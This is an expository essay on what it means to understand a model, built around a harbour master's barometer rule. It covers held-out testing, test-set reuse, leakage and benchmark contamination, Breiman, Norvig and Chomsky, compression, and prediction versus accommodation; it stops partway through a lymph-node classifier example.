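# What it means to understand a model: prediction on held-out data, explanation and counterfactual reasoning

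## Three things people mean by understanding a model

A model is "a convenient simplification of the intricacies observed in the real world" (Deleu, 2025, *Generative Flow Networks*). People build models to predict, explain or control some part of the world. Equations for the orbits of the planets are a model, and so is a computer program that estimates which pneumonia patients are likely to die. Machine learning researchers, who build models by fitting them to data, usually judge a model by how well it predicts cases outside that data. Many philosophers and scientists think understanding also requires an account of why things happen, or an ability to say what would happen if conditions were different.

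A model's phenomenon is the part of the world it is about, such as planetary motion or pneumonia deaths. A trained model is a function that returns an output for each input, using parameters (adjustable numbers) fitted to data. It can be as small as a formula with one parameter or as large as a language model that produces text using billions of them.

A storm-warning rule based on a barometer can serve as an example of a small model. A barometer shows air pressure with a needle on a dial. WeatherSTEM's *Barometer and Weather* gives the rule of thumb that falling pressure can signal an approaching storm and rising pressure usually means fair weather. Suppose a harbour master logs the needle and the weather every day for two years, uses the first year's entries to choose how far the needle must drop before giving a storm warning, and uses the second year's entries to check that choice. The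 warning rule is a trained model with one parameter, the size of the drop. The second year is its held-out data, the examples that played no part in the fitting. If the warnings are accurate in that year too, the rule has predictive generalisation, meaning it predicts well on days it was not fitted to.

### Who understands what

Someone who asks whether anybody understands this model might be asking whether the rule helps the harbour master understand the weather, whether the harbour master understands how the barometer and the rule work, or whether the device itself understands the weather. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) separates the same three questions for AI systems. It distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs, and both from whether the AI itself understands.

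A person can use a model as a means of understanding a phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the representation through which someone grasps the object. When a harbour master uses a barometer to understand the weather, the weather is the object and the barometer is the vehicle, and the harbour master may not know how the barometer works. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that people can likewise use a trained model to understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the computation. Zhu and colleagues agree, but add that people still need to know what the model's results mean and have evidence that the results describe the phenomenon.

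A barometer maker, conversely, may know exactly how air pressure squeezes a metal capsule and how levers carry the movement to the needle, but know no meteorology. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, calls the first kind of knowledge "model understanding" and the second "phenomenon understanding", and observes that computer scientists tend to pursue the former and experts in a scientific field the latter. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes a similar distinction, holding that how easily someone can compute or approximate a model is independent of the model's scientific content.

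With large trained models, model understanding is much harder to get than it is with a barometer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that people know the hardware of a language model very well, and can write down its whole computation as a series of matrix multiplications. Even so, nobody can predict all of its capabilities from its training objective, its data and its architecture. A simpler case appears in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), where a researcher predicts school mathematics grades, first with a linear formula in one variable and then with a three-layer neural network that uses every available variable. The average squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but it is no longer clear what the fitted numbers correspond to in the pupils or their schooling. (Some of that gain presumably comes from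 the extra variables and not from the network.)

Understanding a trained model as a whole is also different from understanding one of its outputs, such as a decision to refuse a loan. Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that nobody can understand a particular decision without some grasp of the model that produced it.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys an already heated dispute over whether language models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. The dispute continues, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) sorts the participants into three camps. One camp freely applies words like "understanding" to language models, another holds that mathematical and statistical terms describe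 the models better, and a third thinks the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good.

Queloz and Beckmann reject all three positions, and their argument against the third is directly relevant to prediction. They imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual patient. The model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but a model that relies on shortcuts and superficial cues could get the same score. The doctor could look instead at the model's record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the causes of the disease, which the doctor was hoping to learn. So the doctor needs to know something about how the model reaches its answers. Someone who holds the second position can accept this argument and still decline to call what is missing "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann reply that any vocabulary precise enough to distinguish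 trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones ends up serving the same purpose as that word.

The three questions are not wholly independent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) separates understanding *in* language models from understanding *with* them. It adds, following Sullivan, that how much people can understand with a model depends notably on how much understanding is in it. The dependence cannot be complete, since a barometer has no understanding and still helps people learn about the weather.

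Later sections address each question separately. "What scientists can learn about the world from a model they cannot read" is about people and phenomena, "Tests of whether anyone understands a trained model" is about people and trained models, and "Accurate models tested on questions they were not trained to answer" is about the trained models themselves. The sections before these three examine the standards for settling such questions.

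### Four questions for the harbour master

A good record of storm warnings shows that the harbour master can answer one kind of question. There are at least three others:

- The needle dropped sharply this morning. Will there be a storm tonight?
- Why do storms tend to follow a drop of the needle?
- If someone opened the case and pushed the needle down by hand, would a storm become more likely?
- Last Tuesday the needle dropped and a storm came. Would the storm have come if the needle had been stuck?

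Answering the question about tonight requires a prediction, which is a statement about something not yet observed, based on things already observed. The warning rule provides one without any information about causes.

The question of why storms follow calls for an explanation, which gives the reason something happens, whereas even an accurate description only records that it does. Here the explanation is a common cause, air pressure, which both moves the needle and brings the storm. The log would not establish this even if it had a column for the true pressure. In a fanciful world where the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storms, needle and storms would still go together, and the connection would still disappear among days with the same pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes the general point that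 a common cause and a causal chain can imply the same statistical relationships. A warning rule could therefore earn the same score in that world as in ours. People rule out the fanciful world because they know how barometers work, and that knowledge comes from outside the log.

Pushing the barometer's needle by hand is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the barometer to show that interventions must be designed carefully. If an experimenter reads the true pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle will still predict storms although it causes none. The change has to be "surgical", so that it could affect the weather only through the needle. If a randomising device chooses the position, for example, the needle no longer predicts storms.

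*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a small simulation of this situation. A dog wants to walk in the sunshine, and its house has a barometer with a button that forces the reading to "high". In the first experiment, the pressure is equally likely to be high or low at each step, and the barometer is right 90% of the time. High pressure is followed by sunshine, and low pressure by rain, 90% of the time. Without the button, a high reading means that the probability of sunshine at the next step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. When the button produces the high reading, the probability is 0.5, the same as with no barometer.

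Ashton then trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, which learn by trial and error from rewards, ten times each with the true pressure hidden. In every run, A2C learned to wait for a high reading, while DQN learned to press the button whenever the reading was low. DQN's average reward was 2.05, compared with 4.15 for A2C. Ashton hypothesizes that DQN's stored experience mixed genuine high readings with ones produced by pressing the button. This is a toy problem from 2020 with small networks, and A2C's success shows that the mistake is avoidable, so the result doesn't tell us what current systems can do. It does show that a reading can predict an outcome well even when changing the reading does nothing to bring that outcome about.

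The question about last Tuesday is a counterfactual in the strict sense, because it concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. If the needle had been stuck, the storm would clearly still have come, because the needle doesn't affect the weather. It is harder to say whether the storm would have come if the *pressure* had stayed high. In Ashton's simulated weather, high pressure still brings rain one time in ten. Whether last Tuesday would have been one of those times depends on the other conditions that day, so overall frequencies can't settle it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) draws the same contrast in medicine, between asking how the probability of heart failure changes if a patient takes up regular exercise and asking whether a given patient would have had heart failure if they had started exercising a year earlier.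 The paper notes that the second kind of question can be harder to answer.

Many writers call any what-if question counterfactual, including questions about interventions that nobody has yet made. Páez, for instance, applies the term to the question of what would happen to global temperatures if all human activity ceased. "What-if question" is the safer term for all such questions.

### The two standards

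On one standard, a person or a trained model shows understanding of a phenomenon by predicting held-out data well. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the usual practice of training a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest, and treats generalisation as the decisive test of a good model. The harbour master with a year of accurate warnings meets this standard.

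The other standard is the ability to give explanations and answer what-if questions. Páez gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. On Páez's view, this person knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why, because they could not say how an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa would affect the temperature. A worry about automated research is based on the same standard. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes the view that an archive of correct AI-generated findings fails to fulfil one of the fundamental aims of science if no one can explain them.

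Explaining and answering what-if questions do not always go together, and not everyone would group them. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) reports that philosophers distinguish prediction, explanation, manipulation and understanding as separate aims of science. People can value more than one of these. The 2020 work on the brain that treats generalisation as the litmus test also calls our ability to understand a model's mechanism the model's most prized property, and acknowledges that machine learning tends to sacrifice it.

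Either standard can apply to any of the three questions about who understands what. For example, someone trying to understand a trained model might predict its outputs on new inputs, or might explain why it gave a certain output and say which change to the input would have altered it.

Some authors treat the second standard as a wider form of the first. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, given the laws of nature and the circumstances, which brings explanation close to prediction. Beckmann and Queloz write that understanding helps an agent to manage "counterfactual predictions". On this view, the harbour master who says that pushing the needle will not bring a storm is also making a prediction, but about a condition that never occurs in the log, and anyone can test it by pushing the needle. The claim about last Tuesday is harder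 to treat as a prediction, because nobody can run last Tuesday again with the needle stuck.

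## How training, validation and test data measure a model

The harbour master fitted one rule to one year of entries and checked it on another. Machine learning researchers usually try many models. Choosing among them can overfit the data, just as fitting a model can, so researchers usually divide the data into three parts.

Suppose the harbour master now has five years of entries and a dozen candidate rules, some of which add wind direction and one of which is a small neural network. The steps are:

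1. Set aside three years for training, one for validation and one for testing.
2. Fit each candidate's parameters to the training years, by searching for the values that make its errors there as small as possible.
3. Score every fitted candidate on the validation year and keep the best. These scores also settle whatever fitting leaves open, such as the size of the network or when to stop training it.
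4. Score the winner on the test year, once, and report that number.

The training error would be a poor measure to report, because a rule that stored every past day's weather would make no errors on those days. The winner's validation score is more informative but still biased in the winner's favor. Even if all twelve candidates were equally good, one would score best by luck. The test year played no part in fitting or choosing the model, so the score on that year doesn't have this bias.

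When data are scarce, setting aside two years leaves less for training than researchers can easily spare, so they commonly use cross-validation instead. The researcher cuts the data into k equal parts (often five or ten), trains on all but one, scores the model on the part left out, repeats this until each part has been left out once, and averages the k scores. The average describes the fitting method more than any single fitted model, and its error bars are hard to estimate accurately. With five parts, any two training sets share three quarters of their data, so the five scores are not independent. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested the usual error-bar formula on 2,047 datasets and found that intervals meant to have 95% coverage had about 55%.

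These ideas are older than modern machine learning. Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of shared evaluation in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and sent the dataset to other researchers by post. In the 1970s the statisticians Mervyn Stone and Seymour Geisser published general accounts of cross-validation. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), held-out scoring became the norm in AI research partly because DARPA, the US defence research agency, had paid for years of grand promises and needed a way to tell whether there was progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what people now call the common task framework, in which everyone gets the same training data and the same precisely defined task, and the organisers score entries on data the entrants have not seen. The statistician David Donoho, quoted in the course note *Pre-read*, thought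 this the single idea from machine learning "most lacking attention in today's statistical training".

### What the test score estimates

A loss is a number for how bad a prediction is. For a storm warning it can be 0 when the warning rule is right and 1 when it is wrong. The test score of a model f is its average loss on the n test examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the recorded answer and ℓ the loss. People want to know the expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss over the whole source of the examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating the test score as an estimate of the expected loss. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one fixed source, and there must be enough of them.

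How many is enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1 and a model fixed in advance, the probability that the test score misses the expected loss by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting that probability to d and solving for t gives the half-width of an interval around the score:

t = √( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and d = 0.05, t is about 0.014. If a model errs on 8% of the test examples, this method puts its expected error between 6.6% and 9.4%. A range calculated this way misses the expected error for at most one test set in twenty. For the harbour master's single year of 365 days, t is about 0.07, and even that is optimistic because stormy days come in runs, so the days are not independent draws.

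The formula does not include the number of parameters in the model or anything else about how the model works, so the same guarantee applies to a one-parameter rule and to a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. This is a large part of the method's appeal.

Suppose a researcher instead scores 1,000 models on the same 10,000 examples and reports the best. By the union bound, the chance that at least one score is off by more than t is at most the sum of the separate chances. This replaces ln(2/d) with ln(2,000/d), so t grows from 0.014 to about 0.023. For a million models, it would be about 0.030. So t grows slowly as the list of models gets longer, provided the researcher wrote the list before seeing any of the scores.

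### Reusing the test set

In practice, researchers see a score, change the model, and test again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this adaptive reuse is worse in principle. Each new model depends on the test data through the earlier scores, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. The union bound has to cover every model the researcher might have ended up with if the scores had been different. Even if each test shows only whether the new version is better, 500 tests allow for 2^500 possible final models. With 10,000 test examples, the bound's half-width is about 0.13, nearly ten times the figure for a single fixed model.

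Inflation on that scale can happen. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues describe a simulation with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables. The variables are random noise and the labels are coin flips, so no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. The simulated analyst keeps only variables whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both halves of the data and is large enough in both, then combines them into one classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scores over 63% on the held-out half. Each check against that half revealed a little about its chance correlations, and the classifier combined information from hundreds of these checks.

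Dwork and colleagues also found that the amount of data needed to answer m questions grows with the logarithm of m if the questions are fixed in advance, but can grow in proportion to m if the analyst chooses them adaptively and gets plain averages back. Their remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If a model's training and held-out scores are close, Thresholdout returns only the training score, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

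Public leaderboards face the same danger from entrants who want to cheat. An entrant can submit random guesses, keep those that happen to score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes a leaderboard designed to stay accurate under this attack.

### What happened to ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same few public test sets for nearly a decade, so those test sets were a good place to look for damage from reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They drew new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and had crowdworkers label them under the original instructions. They also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection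 of tiny images, in a similar way.

Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 new images, sampling error accounts for about one point of that drop.

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write S for the old test set and D for the source it came from, S′ and D′ for the new ones, and L for a model's error rate on each:

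L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket measures adaptation to the old test images, the second a difference between the two sources, and the third ordinary sampling error. Adaptation can't be separated from a difference in source by looking at one model, but comparing models from a whole decade helps. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost more accuracy on the new ones if tuning were to blame, but they lost slightly less. Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and supported this by showing that accuracy returned almost exactly to the old level on a test set of only the easiest new candidates.

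Roth cites the same drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues considered that explanation and found it unlikely, and Freiesleben and Zezulka interpret the result as they do. Other evidence supports their interpretation. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) reports little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform, where entrants tuned against a public score but a test set used only once decided the final ranking.

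Reusing a test set does more harm when the set is small. In Roth's experiments, using test scores to choose among model configurations raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the reported AUC by 0.045. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows, whereas the ImageNet set that most researchers used for testing has 50,000 images. Roth found that the seed effect vanished once datasets reached 5,000 rows.

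Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) explains why shared test sets worked despite all this. Statistical theory called for keeping the test set hidden, but researchers published it online. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," Hardt writes in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The essay argues that shared test sets worked because model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, although accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. In one check, researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a noisy dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and the designs ranked in the same order.

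So claims that one image classifier is better than another have held up well, but specific accuracy figures such as 83% have not. Hoeffding's bound applies to those figures. The bound is correct, but it covers only sampling error, and the difference between two carefully matched data sources turned out to be about ten times as large.

### Leakage

A test score can also mislead because of leakage, which happens when information about the test answers accidentally reaches the model. Suppose the harbour master's log records whether the lifeboat went out that night. A rule that uses this record would predict storms very well on the held-out days, but it would be useless at noon, before anyone knows whether the lifeboat will go out. Shuffling the days before splitting them can cause leakage too. If a storm lasts from Tuesday to Thursday, some of its days may end up in the training data and others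 in the test data. The rule's test score would then be partly based on a storm that was also in its training data.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 648 papers in 30 fields in its latest count, from May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The total depends on which research people have checked for leakage, and AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls a figure of about 650 a likely "vast underestimate".

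Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses in four papers on predicting civil wars in which complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the inputs included stand-ins for the outcome, like the lifeboat column. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

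How much leakage inflates a model's test score depends on what leaks. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 pairs of experiments that were identical except for one deliberate mistake. Copying a fifth of the test examples into the training data raised AUC by 1.5 percentage points on average. Using all the labels, including the test labels, to choose the input variables raised it by 1.9. Rescaling the variables with averages from the whole dataset, which involves no labels, made almost no difference. Roth found the same on a much larger collection.

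The largest effect came from a column that Sharma filled with random categories, each of which was then replaced with its average outcome. The categories carried no information, but when the averages included test rows, each test row's input contained part of its own answer. AUC for logistic regression rose by 5.9 points with about two rows per category and by 0.6 points with fifty, where each answer is a small part of the average. These results all come from small tables of data and older kinds of model.

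### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, which may include the tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions can enter training data. A scrape may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. Collections of example questions and answers used in later training may include items similar to those in the test, and some developers may add test items on purpose to raise a score.

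OpenAI found such contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that the industry had used to track coding ability. Each task comes from a real bug in public software, and the model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later noted that pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could reflect better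 programming or more exposure to the tasks, and pass rates alone can't distinguish the two.

Contamination can inflate models' scores without much changing their ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original test questions and again on paraphrases of them. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect cheating, since a model deliberately trained on one benchmark's test questions fell 17 places when the wording changed. However, the 47 models are from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period, so the result may not hold for current ones.

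Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hardt worries about practice on similar tasks as well as memorised questions. A model trained on a million school mathematics problems will do well on both the original questions and the paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng's comparison would not detect the practice. The model may still rank above one that would have learned more from the same training. Hardt suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

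This reflects a change in what people want the score to mean. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts it as contamination when a model trains on different questions from the same source as the test. In the original procedure, training data normally came from the same source as the test. An image classifier's score was supposed to show how well it did on one source after learning from it, whereas people often read a language model's score as a sign of general ability.

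### Questions outside the procedure

Even when the test set is large, free of leakage and used only once, the loss compares only the model's output with the recorded answer. A diagnostic model that relies on shortcuts, like the one the doctor had to worry about, therefore gets full credit for every right answer.

GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts weather, was the first machine learning model to beat a leading operational forecasting system on several measures of the WeatherBench benchmark. But Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the benchmark's standard measures do not check whether a forecast is physically plausible. At longer ranges, models like GraphCast often produce blurred forecasts, because a smooth map has a lower average error than one that shows a sharp storm in the wrong place. High-scoring models have also failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, the sensitivity of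 weather to tiny changes in its starting state.

The expected loss is also an average over data from one source, and the procedure doesn't estimate the loss on data from any other. If the harbour master uses the rule on a coast where storms follow smaller drops in pressure, five years of entries from the old harbour put no limit on how large its error could be there. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand also changes the source, so a rule could be wrong on every day someone did this without its test error being any higher.

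## The case for treating predictive success as understanding

Many people who know the limits of test scores still think predictive success is the best evidence of understanding a phenomenon. Some think understanding is little more than the ability to predict. Their arguments come from statistics, linguistics, information theory and philosophy.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) divides statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, about 98% of the profession by Breiman's estimate, assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a straight-line relationship plus random noise. They then fit the parameters and draw conclusions from the fitted values. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts held-out cases well. Breiman belonged to the second group. He had spent thirteen years as a consultant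 on problems such as forecasting the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles.

Breiman's central point is that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are first about the model, and apply to nature only as far as the model behaves like nature. The obvious check is to give both the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the model predicts badly, the conclusions may be wrong. Data modellers relied instead on goodness-of-fit tests, which are meant to detect a mismatch between the model's assumed form and the data. In a simulation with seven input variables, Breiman found that the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

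One of Breiman's examples uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression with all 19 variables did only slightly better, with an error rate of 17.4% on held-out patients. Its coefficients made variables 7 and 11 look the most important, but with those two alone the error rate rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives.

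A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3%. To find out which variables its predictions depended on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of only 14.3%. Even logistic regression had a lower error rate with variable 12 alone (15.7%) than with all 19 variables.

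So a doctor who trusted the original coefficients would have had the wrong idea about which measurements go with death, and the poor predictions were a warning of this. That supports Breiman's view that a model that predicts poorly gives unreliable information. The example gives less support to his claim that better prediction brings "more reliable information about the underlying data mechanism". Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated and could stand in for each other, so the doctor can't tell from the forest's accuracy which of them affects survival, or whether either does. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions, which had about the same test error but each gave a different picture of the data.

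In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as the effect on American cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, and accepted that a model built from scientific knowledge and whatever data exist is a reasonable choice in such cases. This is a large concession, because the X-ray question is a what-if question.

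Bradley Efron objected that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. Breiman answered that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith people can have in the variables it picks out. But the barometer's needle could be the most important variable in an excellent storm forecast without causing any storms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, also objected. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he recalls being unhappy with the heavy emphasis on prediction in Breiman's paper. Pearl had taken Breiman to be separating models that describe data from models of the process that generates them, although the word "cause" did not appear.

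Treating an accurate model as an explanation also has practical problems. Del Giudice notes in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that researchers who optimise a model for prediction often bias it deliberately to prevent overfitting. For example, many methods shrink every estimated effect towards zero, which can reduce the error on new cases but tends to make the estimates smaller than the real effects. Other accurate models are too complex to interpret.

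### Norvig, Chomsky and psychology

At an MIT symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that people who build statistical models of language define success as approximating "unanalyzed data", a notion of success he called new in the history of science. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Norvig belongs to Breiman's algorithmic camp, and the Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011) summarises his basic stance as the belief that a simple model can't necessarily describe nature's black box.

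Norvig grants that engineering success is not the sole goal of science, but calls it "evidence (but not proof)" of a scientifically successful model. One of Chomsky's own examples illustrates this. In 1957 Chomsky wrote that English speakers had never encountered either "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse order, though only the first is grammatical. He used this to argue against models that rely on the frequencies of word sequences. Norvig trained a crude model of that kind on books published between 1800 and 1954, too early to contain Chomsky's sentence. Though fitted only to predict words, the model gave the grammatical version about 10,000 times the probability of the other.

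Two other examples in the essay are more awkward for Norvig's side. The first is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". Norvig checked it against a trillion words of English and found that "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time, but adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%. A model that stored the frequency of every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate, but Norvig admits that it would offer no concise insight into how spelling works, and that such insight would take knowledge of sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from.

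The second is about the US Supreme Court, where each justice shakes hands with every other when they meet. With n justices there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table of the answers for 0 to 9 justices gives the same predictions, so no test within that range could favour the formula. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, but the table would have no entry. Norvig regards the two as the same theory as long as there are at most nine justices, and thinks that people who prefer the formula must have reasons other than the theory itself, such as a better understanding of the problem. Chomsky could reply that such understanding is the goal of science.

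Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychology's focus on causes has filled the field with intricate theories of mental mechanisms that have "little (or unknown) ability to predict future behaviors". If nobody has tested whether a theory predicts anything, it's hard to know whether it describes a real mechanism or only fits past experiments. They also warn that human behaviour may be too complex to capture in any model that people can understand. In many areas, psychologists may have to choose between comprehensible models and accurate ones.

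This is a good argument for testing predictions, but a correct explanation can fail the test. Suppose a careful experiment shows that a leaflet causes some smokers to quit, raising the quit rate from 5% to 7%. The best guess for each smoker is still "won't quit", with or without the leaflet, so knowing who received it doesn't make those guesses more accurate. A theory that predicts individuals poorly may be false, or it may describe only one small cause among many.

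### Compression

Another argument starts from the idea that someone who has found a regularity in some data can describe the data more briefly. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, states this as an inequality:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data outright, L(H) is the number needed to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to specify the data once the hypothesis is known. If the left side is smaller, the hypothesis compresses the data.

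The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that data contain a real pattern if they can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list them. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) discusses one of his examples, a frame of 900 black and white dots. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. Suppose the frame shows five evenly spaced black bars, except that 20 dots are the wrong colour, and that the bars take 60 bits to describe. A 10-bit number can identify any dot, so the exceptions take 200 bits and the whole description takes about 260. If the dots were random, no description would be shorter than the list, so there would be no pattern.

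If two models are equally long, the one that gives the data higher probability compresses them more. When a model gives probability p to what happens, recording the outcome takes another −log₂ p bits. A storm forecast that gave 90% to the correct outcome leaves 0.15 bits to record, while one that gave it 10% leaves 3.3. A lookup table that memorises every past day's weather leaves nothing to record, but it is as long as the data, so it doesn't compress them.

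On this view, a model that compresses data captures a real pattern in it, and understanding a phenomenon means having a short description from which a great deal follows. The view also explains why the handshake formula seems better than the table, since the formula stays the same length however many justices there are.

However, the inequality holds for any regularity in the data, including one that comes from how people collected them. For example, a laboratory might happen to stain nearly all its tumour samples darker than the rest. For 1,000 images of its tissue, "dark means tumour" might take 20 bits to state and leave five exceptions at 10 bits each, for a total of 70 bits. An accurate account of what tumour cells look like might leave no exceptions but take 500 bits. Someone who chose the shortest description would choose the misleading cue, and it would predict well on held-out images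 from the same laboratory.

Freeborn accepts this and treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. The regularity must also survive changes that don't matter to the property in question, such as a different stain. This is sensible, but we can't tell from the 1,000 images which changes those are, so someone has to know already that a stain doesn't make tissue cancerous.

### Prediction and accommodation

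Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting evidence than for accommodating it. A theory accommodates evidence if people built it to fit that evidence, and otherwise predicts it. General relativity predicted that the sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expedition later confirmed it. If Einstein had tuned the theory to produce the right amount of bending, the agreement would have been less impressive.

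In 2004, the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober traced the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting. Someone who adjusts a theory until it fits all the available evidence may also have fitted accidents in that evidence, and a close fit can't show whether this has happened. Those accidents are unlikely to recur in evidence the theorist did not use, so success there suggests that the theory captures a stable pattern. On this account, accommodation is worse than prediction only when the theorist has no other protection against overfitting, such as a penalty for extra parameters.

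Testing on held-out data seems to bring this advantage into machine learning routinely. Pizzochero and Ratti disagree, arguing that a correct output on held-out data from the same source as the training data is accommodation.

In one example, an image classifier was trained to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The images were small patches of tissue from two Dutch hospitals, which prepare and stain their slides differently. The network learned only from the first hospital's patches, with two of that hospital's ten slides held out for testing. Average AUC over five training runs was 0.98 on those two slides and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from the second hospital.

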